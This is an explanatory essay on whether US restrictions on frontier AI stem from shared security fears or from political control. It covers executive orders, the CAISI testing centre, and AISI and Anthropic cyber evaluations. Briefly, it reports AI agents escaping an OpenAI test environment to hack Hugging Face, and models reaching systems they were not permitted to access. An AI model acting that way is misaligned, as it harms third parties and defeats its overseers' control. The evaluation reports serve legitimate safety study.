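# Why governments restrict frontier AI: shared security concern or political control

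## Frontier AI restrictions and the dispute over why governments want them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Since 2023, federal and state governments in the United States have begun to limit who may build, release or use these models. Presidents of both parties have issued orders about them, states including California and New York have passed laws, and in June 2026 federal export rules led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. Officials mostly cite security, since a model that can find security flaws in a bank's software can help thieves as well as the bank. Critics, including some officeholders, suspect that restrictions serve the people in power by limiting what everyone else can do and say with AI.

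The frontier moves every few months, so a rule needs a fixed way to identify the models it covers. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered large, broadly trained models that could pose serious dangers, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by escaping human control. Because danger is hard to measure in advance, the order used a threshold of 10^26 training operations as a proxy until the Commerce Department could settle on a better measure. State bills have since adopted the same method, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments by the Washington think tank CSIS.

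Under President Donald Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities, not a computing threshold. There are decent reasons to keep such a test secret, but outsiders cannot check the result, whereas they can at least estimate how much computing went into a model.

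### How a government can restrict a model

Statutes are the hardest restrictions to reverse, since only another vote or a court can undo them, and legislatures debate them in public. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law, so the existing statutes come from the states. California enacted its law in September 2025 and New York followed in December. Both laws mainly require developers to disclose their safety precautions.

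An executive order is quicker to issue than legislation but weaker. It instructs federal agencies, binds private companies only where an existing statute gives it authority, and can be revoked by the next president with a signature. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry for national defence, to make developers report to the government.

Export controls are rules on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. They can also affect Americans using a chatbot in the United States, because a company that cannot sort its users by citizenship may have to cut off all of them to comply.

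A procurement ban stops the government from buying a company's products. The products stay legal, but the ban can deter other customers who want government contracts of their own. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic, and two courts have since examined the department's motives.

Informal requests leave the least evidence. Officials ask a company to wait or to change something, and the company agrees. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes how OpenAI announced the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model after negotiating with the government. The White House then said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process "very productive". However, a company has nothing to appeal against if officials never formally decided anything. De facto licensing is the usual name for a situation in which companies need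 the government's consent in practice, although no law requires a licence.

### The government's testing centre

A small office in the Commerce Department does much of the technical work. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and concentrates on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

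CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI entered theirs in August 2024, under President Biden, and that CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Developers typically hand over a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can find capabilities the safeguards would hide. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Axios puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million a year, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million to carry out the tasks in Trump's AI plan.

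The name has since changed again, to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its list of duties is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### From Biden's order to the 2026 midterms

- 30 October 2023: Biden, a Democrat, ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government.
- 20 January 2025: Trump, a Republican, rescinded Biden's order on the day he returned to office, the date that NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* gives.
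- 5 May 2026: CAISI widened federal testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a month after Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their strongest models before other partners get them.
- 12 June 2026: The government barred non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, and Anthropic withdrew both.
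- Early August 2026: The administration introduced its voluntary review, which, according to POLITICO Pro's *Washington's Fight Over Advanced AI*, exempts open-weight models, the kind whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
- 8 to 12 September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon quit the industry, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and within days the heads of both companies and of xAI were calling for slower development, as eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) recounts.
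- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 in the House by the count of Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*.

Trump's part in this sequence is odd. He scrapped a reporting requirement that, according to Axios, Republicans and industry had regarded as overreach. Seventeen months later, his own administration intervened against a particular company's models, which Biden's order had never done. From January 2027 he will also face a Congress controlled by Democrats. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, points out that they will be able to investigate the administration and bargain over its spending, so each party will have some power.

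### Two explanations

According to the shared-security explanation, officials are broadly sincere about their reasons, and members of both parties see the same evidence, fear the same harms, and act when the evidence gets bad enough. On this account, Trump changed course because the facts changed. CSIS ties the shift to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then spoke of an order requiring such models to be "proven safe" before release, but the order Trump signed made the review voluntary.

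The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes worse incidents reported over the summer. A swarm of AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users in unnamed countries had also tried to get Anthropic's Claude to help with research relevant to bioweapons. Someone worried about either incident could want restrictions without having a hidden agenda.

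The political-control explanation starts with what people can do with a capable model. A local activist can use one to read ten thousand pages of council records over a weekend, or to write software that once took a company to build. Officeholders may not welcome that. They may also like having a say over which companies prosper and what political content a widely used model produces. On this account, fear of hackers is a convenient justification for restrictions, especially because much of the evidence is secret.

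At least one member of the administration's cabinet shares this suspicion with its opponents. In a Department of Commerce statement on the renaming of CAISI, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", alleging that security was a pretext rather than the real reason. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, saw the same renaming as a sign of bipartisan support for the centre's work. The renaming had therefore drawn both explanations a year before anyone withdrew a model.

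A related charge is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, raised it against AI laboratories in September 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, quote him telling the laboratories' chiefs to slow down on their own if they were really frightened. If they held out for legislation instead, he would regard their alarm as a bid for capture or "an election-season psyop". This charge differs somewhat from that of political control because the companies gain the power and officials merely let them have it.

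### Bipartisan or partisan, security or control

People arguing about why governments restrict frontier AI tend to conflate whether both parties share the concern with whether the aim is security or political control. The answers to these two questions can combine in any of four ways, so it is a mistake to cite a bipartisan bill as proof that the aim was security, or a party-line quarrel as proof of a grab for power.

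Both parties may want security. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that two House Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, are founding an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2026) warned a subcommittee led by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Andy Kim about companies racing to automate their own research. Neither the caucus nor the hearing obviously favours one party.

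A security fear can be well founded even if only one party voices it. An AI-run attack on a power grid would be just as dangerous if only Democrats worried about it. In mid-September 2026 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI and accused the administration of "looking the other way". Trump responded to the general alarm by writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency legislation would lose the race with China. The parties' leaders were more divided than the parties themselves, since eNCA also reports that a Republican congresswoman, Anna Paulina Luna, called for a special session on AI.

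Political control can also be the aim of a single party. Trump's order of January 2025, which the Federal Register (2025) published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Democrats have reason to worry about who decides what counts as ideological bias. Republicans have similar reason to worry about Biden's order, which named disinformation and bias among the harms it meant to address and committed AI policy to "advancing equity". Each passage has an innocent reading, but each also gives an administration a way to favour the views it likes, so the other party would resist it.

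People forget the remaining case, in which both parties want control. For example, incumbents in both parties would have reason to like a rule that kept the public from using the best models to search legislators' financial disclosures, and it might well pass by a large bipartisan margin. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, alleges something similar about the current Congress. Newsweek reports that he says technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws, and that he doubts Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it". He offers little evidence in that exchange, but the possibility is enough to show why a bill's purpose cannot be inferred from its party support alone.

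### Motive and effect

A rule that officials sincerely adopt for security can still increase political control, so even a confident answer about their motives would not settle the rule's effects.

CAISI shows how that might happen. Even if everyone involved in setting up government testing wanted only to catch dangerous models, the result is an office that sees the strongest systems early and companies that would rather not displease it. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. By November the centre's officials were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at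 the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The move could simply be an attempt to coordinate agencies better, but either way, the president's staff are now closer to the testing and outsiders see less of the results.

A restriction imposed for a bad reason can also make the public safer. An official who wants leverage over a troublesome company might delay a model that really is dangerous.

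The effects of restrictions matter because people live with them and because powers outlast the officials who create them. Biden's staff negotiated testing agreements that Trump's staff then rewrote, and whoever takes office in 2029 may inherit the voluntary review along with companies' habit of asking Washington first. Motives matter partly because a court may strike down an act whose stated purpose is a pretext. They also help predict what officials will do next. Once a company fixes a security flaw, an official worried about hacking should be satisfied, but one who wants control will probably find another objection.

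Government restrictions on frontier AI often have no single motive. An order passes through a dozen agencies before the president signs it, and a bill needs the votes of hundreds of members, some of whom may fear a cyberattack while others may want more influence over AI companies.

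## The argument that security concerns shared by both parties drive restrictions

People who attribute the restrictions to shared security concerns note that AI models became able to harm people who had never used them. After security officials saw the evidence, an administration opposed to AI regulation began testing models before release. This reversal makes the argument much stronger, because officials who dislike regulation have little reason to invent a danger that calls for it.

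Harm to third parties matters because the victims cannot avoid it by switching products. Someone whose chatbot gives bad tax advice can use another, but a hospital does not have that option when a criminal uses a model to lock its records, because it was never the model's customer. Even politicians who want very little regulation tend to accept that governments should prevent this sort of harm, much as they accept laws against burglary.

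### What Claude Mythos Preview could do in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years.

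An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning, so attackers might no longer need much skill. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The abilities came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so competitors would probably reach them too.

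Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound formidable, and it could not publish most of its evidence because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was weakly defended and nobody was watching for intruders, so the result did not show whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

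Sceptics were right about part of Anthropic's claim. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure skill at writing exploits, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Its skill at finding flaws was harder to judge, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits and a bigger search would have found more flaws anyway. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that the abilities were more than hype, and that wide access to them would force everyone to repair software much faster. Even by this more cautious assessment, security officials had reason to worry in April.

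### The harder test in December

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a tougher simulated network without the weak route that testers had deliberately put in its earlier networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

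| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security team, and an alert one might well have caught the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Even so, AISI believes the models can do more than the test showed.

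The test was run with the safeguards off, so it shows roughly how much GPT-6.2 Astra could help someone who stole it or bypassed its safeguards. An ordinary subscriber should get much less help. The result therefore supports guarding the model and checking its safeguards more than it supports withholding the protected version from the public. OpenAI took a similar approach, releasing the model with tighter safeguards and keeping a more permissive version for approved security users.

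AISI's result also supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, the top tier of its scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that tier by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

The December results suggest that officials who expected rapid progress in April were right. In about eight months, the best result went from three successes in ten on a weakly defended network to success in every completed run on a hardened one. These results came too late to have caused restrictions that began in the spring.

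### How the administration changed course

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Sacks, then the White House AI lead, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up an atmosphere of fear. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, collects these remarks and describes what followed. As late as spring 2026, the administration was pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills.

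The National Security Agency then began using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Microsoft products, so at least some security officials could see its abilities for themselves. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. It cited security, but also a worry that Anthropic would not have enough computing power left for government customers, a shortage the company denied. By early May officials were discussing a working group with technology executives and a formal government review of new models, similar to one that Britain was developing. Trump had dropped much the same idea when he revoked Biden's order. CAISI's wider testing agreements and the June order soon followed.

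It is unclear who pushed hardest for the change. The officials who described the plan to the New York Times, whose report Platformer quotes, declined to be named. Among those who spoke publicly, Hassett went furthest when he talked about models being "proven safe" before release. Sacks had recently left his White House post for a seat on an advisory council, which may have helped officials who wanted testing.

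During the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, while the Pentagon was trying to exclude the company, one group of officials was phasing its models out of government and another was extending Mythos to more agencies. The second group evidently thought the model too useful, or too dangerous in other hands, to withhold from agencies because of the quarrel. If the White House had cared only about punishing Anthropic, it would have had no reason to help agencies obtain the company's best product.

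Elections could instead explain the timing of the restrictions. Public hostility to data centres was growing, including among Trump's voters, and a tougher line on AI companies might have helped Republicans in November. A politician could support restrictions for this reason without fearing hackers or wanting to control anyone's speech.

Security officials abroad were also alarmed. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both cyberattack and cyberdefence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). China's top intelligence official and the chair of the G20's financial stability board voiced similar concerns. None of these foreign officials gains when Trump acquires power over American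 AI companies. But the Five Eyes agencies share intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be.

### Urgency and party politics

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, has argued that urgent security issues are hard to politicise. One possible reason is that a party can make an issue partisan only if some voters would lose from the other side's policy, and hardly anyone loses when a hospital's network becomes safer. Another is that a politician who blocks a precaution risks taking the blame for the next attack.

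Covid-19 is a counterexample to Bullock's claim. It was urgent and deadly, yet Republicans and Democrats soon fought over masks, closures and vaccines. Everyone could feel the burden of those measures, whereas testing a model before release means little more than a short wait for the public. If that is the relevant difference, the claim should hold fairly well for testing and less well for anything that would slow the whole industry.

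In September 2026 the debate turned to slowing the industry down, and the parties did split. Trump dismissed the new warnings as the work of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes a president who opposed any slowdown and Democrats who agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. This fits poorly with the shared-security explanation, because Trump, who had signed the June order, did not sound afraid.

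One reply is that he was dismissing a different danger. An official can worry about a model that breaks into banks and still regard talk of AI escaping human control as science fiction. But by then the distinction had become harder to maintain. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems they were not supposed to access. Most of them got in by basic means, such as login details that someone had left exposed.

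A better reply is that the explanation does not depend on Trump's personal beliefs, since a president can sign an order because his security staff want it. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that his task force on "super intelligence" had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Other Republicans took the September warnings more seriously than he did. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him that "we must slow down development", though polls in his swing state may have influenced him too. Speaker Johnson rejected a moratorium but proposed a summit with the laboratories and said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution". His answer suggests that he accepted there was a problem but distrusted the proposed remedies. Meanwhile, a few senators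 from both parties were working on narrower rules for testing.

### Whether restrictions answer the danger

Even when a danger is real, a particular restriction may not reduce it. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers mostly used ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. A rule about who may use the latest model from Anthropic or OpenAI does not stop a criminal from using an open model they have already downloaded, and the voluntary review does not cover such models.

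*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the same objection more broadly. Governments that concentrate on a few closed models may neglect routine measures such as secure logins and protection against phishing, in which fake messages trick people into giving up passwords. Attackers also do not always need the newest model. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

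Supporters of restrictions can reply that delay gives companies time to fix the flaws that the strongest models find, since open models tend to take some months to catch up. There is some evidence that companies have used this time. Epoch AI counted serious software flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, and in May 2026 the number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 262%. By the autumn, the volunteers and companies behind Linux, which runs much of the internet, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Attacks did not rise noticeably until September, about five months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos. This timing is consistent with defenders having used a head start, though nobody can say how many attacks there would have been without the restriction.

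This reply best supports a temporary limit on a model with new abilities. It gives little support for withholding a model from the public once similar models are freely available, because the restriction then stops only people who obey the law.

### Using a real threat for other ends

Officials can also exploit a real threat for political ends. Critics cited by Platformer fear that the administration will hold back models whose answers it considers "woke", or demand favours from companies in return for approval. Secrecy would make such abuse easier to hide. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework for testing models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

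RUSI describes the underlying process as securitisation, in which officials present an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group must handle it outside ordinary politics. The think tank accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but it objects that a few people now decide who may use the models, by standards nobody else can see. A company the government has just labelled a security risk is also poorly placed to refuse a "voluntary" request.

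Defenders of the restrictions are partly right about secrecy, because a published hacking test would show companies what to train for and might reveal to adversaries what American agencies worry about. But a government can keep its test questions secret and still publish who makes the decision, on what legal basis, and how a company can appeal. The European Union's AI Act publicly sets out when its regulator may demand information about a model or evaluate it. The danger from hackers does not prevent the United States from doing the same.

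## The argument that restrictions serve political control

People who suspect officials of restricting AI for political ends disagree about who would benefit. Some fear a particular party, some the state in general, and some whoever is in office. Others think the AI companies would benefit.

Some of the evidence for these suspicions is testimony about what officials said in private. Much of it is predictions about what a regulator would do if Congress created one. Little of it consists of documented acts, such as a published order or a change that a company admits making. Predictions about a future regulator can be a good reason to oppose creating one, but they cannot explain why officials restricted models last June.

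### Partisan censorship

David Sacks is the main advocate of the view that one party will use restrictions to control speech. In November 2026 he predicted that a federal AI department would refuse to approve new models until they suppressed speech it disfavoured. He had given a related warning in June, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. "AI won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality," Sacks wrote, as ANI's *David Sacks Warns Government AI Control Could Create 'CCP-Style Social Credit System'* (2026) reports.

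The government could censor AI models without a censorship law. Congress would first create an agency to approve models on security grounds that hardly anyone opposes. The agency's staff would later read "harm" broadly enough to include misinformation or bias. A company with a finished model loses money every week it waits, so if an official mentioned that the model's answers about an election were troubling, the company would change them and get its approval. When a social network deletes a post, at least the person who wrote it notices, but a chatbot's users would have no way of knowing that its answers had been changed.

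Republicans in Congress cite social media as a precedent. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) describes a months-long campaign to make Facebook, Google and Amazon remove posts, videos and books. By the end of 2021, according to the report, Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies in direct response to the administration's criticism. A Senate Commerce Committee document accuses the Biden administration of turning CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, into a censorship agency. Congress had created CISA with wide bipartisan support to protect national security. If the accusation is right, an agency created with support from both parties can still be misused later.

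In December 2024 the House committee's Republican staff extended the argument to AI in a report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*. They accused the Biden administration of pressing developers to build its views on misinformation and equity into their models, and they urged Congress to avoid rules that would give officials leverage over what models say. The day before, a bipartisan House task force led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu had published a 253-page report with 89 recommendations on AI, as Iyer and Hendrix (2024) recount in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*.

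Officials are documented criticising social media platforms, and the platforms changed their rules, but it is harder to establish whether the criticism caused the changes. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to these contacts because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, so the plaintiffs could not adequately trace their injuries to the government. The court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. An AI licence would give officials much more leverage, because they could keep a product off the market, a power the White House never had over Facebook.

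Sacks's fear of what Democrats might do with an AI department cannot explain why a Republican administration delayed the models in 2026 without such a department. Sacks himself objected to the delay. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes him praising Trump's earlier, more permissive strategy and adding, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." His theory could still prove correct about a later administration. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting an agency to named dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, and forbidding it to consider lawful speech. An official could still hint at other demands, but the law would protect a company that ignored them.

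### Andreessen's account of his meetings with Biden officials

Marc Andreessen, who helped create the first widely used web browser and now invests in start-ups, says that in spring 2024 Biden officials told him they meant to run AI through a few large companies. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that November that the plan was "full government control" and that the officials' advice was "don't even start startups", according to the transcript in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. In another account, which Mind Matters quotes, "very senior people in the White House" said that the days of freely releasing AI code on the internet were over. In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the meetings were "absolutely horrifying" and had played a key role in his decision to endorse Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very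 scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024).

It is unclear which officials said this. A sympathetic conservative blogger at Power Line (2024) watched the whole Rogan interview and was still unsure whether anyone from the administration had laid out such a plan.

An earlier version of Andreessen's account is also rather different. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a July 2024 conversation between Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, in which the complaint is that the White House thinks it knows "startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies will be able to build big models. Plenty of people in the industry shared that prediction about the cost of AI. By November, Andreessen was describing a plan to make it come true. He may have been discreet in July, or an official may have told him that start-ups could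 not compete, and he later remembered it as a threat that they would not be allowed to.

Sam Altman, who also met with the administration, contradicted him on the same podcast. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," Altman told Weiss, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that OpenAI and other companies had met with officials, but that nobody had ever proposed such a bargain, and he doubted that the administration was competent enough to carry one out.

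Neither Altman nor Andreessen is a neutral witness. OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies, so Altman had a reason to deny that the arrangement existed. Andreessen's firm invests in the start-ups that would have lost out. He gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, which also discloses that he and his wife were early investors in the publication. Sacks endorsed Andreessen's account in March 2026, when MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site, revived it during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but his endorsement does not independently corroborate it.

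The public record fits Altman's version better. Biden's 2023 order required reports but did not forbid anyone from starting a company. In July 2024, a couple of months after the meetings, a Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for the time being. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to abolish such models, although some officials may have wanted one and lost the argument.

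Even if Andreessen's memory is accurate, he mostly describes a plan about who may build AI. He told Weiss that AI censorship would be "a million times more dangerous" than social media censorship, but that is his own forecast. The officials in these accounts discuss companies and code but do not mention which political opinions a model may express.

### An empowered public as a threat to the state

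A broader suspicion applies to governments of any party. If a cheap model gives everyone abilities that only governments and large organisations used to have, rulers lose some of their leverage and may want to regain it.

*Maybe A.I. Will Be a Threat—To Governments*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, uses China as its example. Fang Binxing, who helped design the country's internet censorship system, had warned that chatbots were a big challenge to governments. His system blocks particular sites and pages, but a censor can't block parts of a model in the same way because what it has learned is spread throughout it. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted that people in China would seek out the best models, which China would not have censored. The article then suggests that lawmakers elsewhere want to regulate AI before they understand it because they already know it is powerful.

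That last step is a guess about motive. People often want to regulate powerful things they do not understand because they are afraid of them, not necessarily to protect their own position. The Chinese example is also out of date, because China has since built strong models of its own and so did not have to choose between falling behind and letting in uncensored foreign ones.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who teaches the subject online, explained the mechanism in much more detail in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper on frontier regulation, many of whose authors had links to OpenAI or Google. Howard argues that because these models are general-purpose tools, nobody can guarantee that one will never do harm, just as nobody can build a pen that cannot write a blackmail note. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the public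 away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service built on it, such as ChatGPT.

People inside AI companies keep the full version of the model. They can study it, retrain it and use it to build a better successor, so their lead grows. Anyone who wants power then has to join one of these companies, steal a model, or get a job in the government department that decides who may have one. Howard says a licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Whoever controlled a secret model that most people relied on for information could shape what those people believed.

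Howard's argument is about the effects of licensing and does not assume that officials have bad intentions, so it is not evidence of why governments want licensing. It does explain why someone with bad intentions would find a licensing board attractive.

Howard argues in the essay that controls would concentrate power dangerously, but also that they cannot work, because a model is only a file of numbers that people can copy. He reconciles the two claims by saying that controls would mainly keep out law-abiding people. A thief could still steal a model, and a large company could train its own at a cost he then estimated at about $100 million, but ordinary people would have only the restricted service. The recent British reports of criminals using open models and illegally resold access partly support this.

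He proposes regulating how people use models rather than their development. He would require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and he would secure the laboratories and machines that an attacker would need. Since a model does nothing until someone uses it, he reasons, "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". That claim has been hard to defend since summer 2026, when the agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment. A rule covering only how customers use a finished product would not have applied to them.

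Kenan Malik (2024), a British writer, makes a similar complaint from the left in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*. He borrows an example from a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells, in which an enlightened elite takes over the world after an atomic war because it does not trust the common man. Malik sees the same contempt in the claim that AI is too dangerous for democratic control. But the people he accuses mostly run companies. He quotes an email in which a co-founder of OpenAI told Elon Musk that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup". The emails show that the builders wanted secrecy before any government asked for it. Malik also wrote that AI's problems were social, not existential. Models that can take over a company's network unaided may not threaten human extinction, but they make it harder to treat fear of the technology as mainly a cover for evading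 scrutiny.

*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay by policy analyst Adam Thierer for the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that every revolution in communications has produced calls for central control in the name of safety or jobs. Thierer mainly opposes public ownership. He cites reports that senior Trump officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about taking shares or a cut of the profits, and Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Trump hinted he liked the idea. Owning shares does not restrict a model, but a government that profits from a few companies has a financial reason to discourage the free models that compete with them.

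Sanders would answer that ordinary people do not control AI now. He says its future "must not be decided behind closed doors in Silicon Valley". Some people who object to government control overlook that if the federal government stepped back, a handful of companies, whose chief executives voters cannot remove, would still decide what the public may do with the strongest models.

There is very little evidence that governments restrict frontier AI because they fear their own citizens. None of these writers cites an official who admits to this fear, or a former colleague who heard one express it. The voluntary review also exempts open-weight models, and a government worried about an empowered public would probably have started with them. Officials may have exempted these models only because they lagged behind the frontier or because nobody could enforce a limit on them, in which case the exemption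 may not last.

### Punishing companies that displease the government

Some critics worry that any administration with power over AI companies, whichever party is in office, will use it against those that annoy it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a statement of this concern in October 2026. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) observes that policymakers have hurried to limit AI companies while the government's own power to sanction them has few clear limits. He argues that this puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

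The government can already hurt an AI company by no longer buying from it, restricting its exports, or delaying a review. Suppose it does one of these things after a company refuses an official's request or publicly criticises a policy. The official gives a security reason, which may even be partly true. Punishing that one company still influences all the others, because they become more careful about what they say and what their models output.

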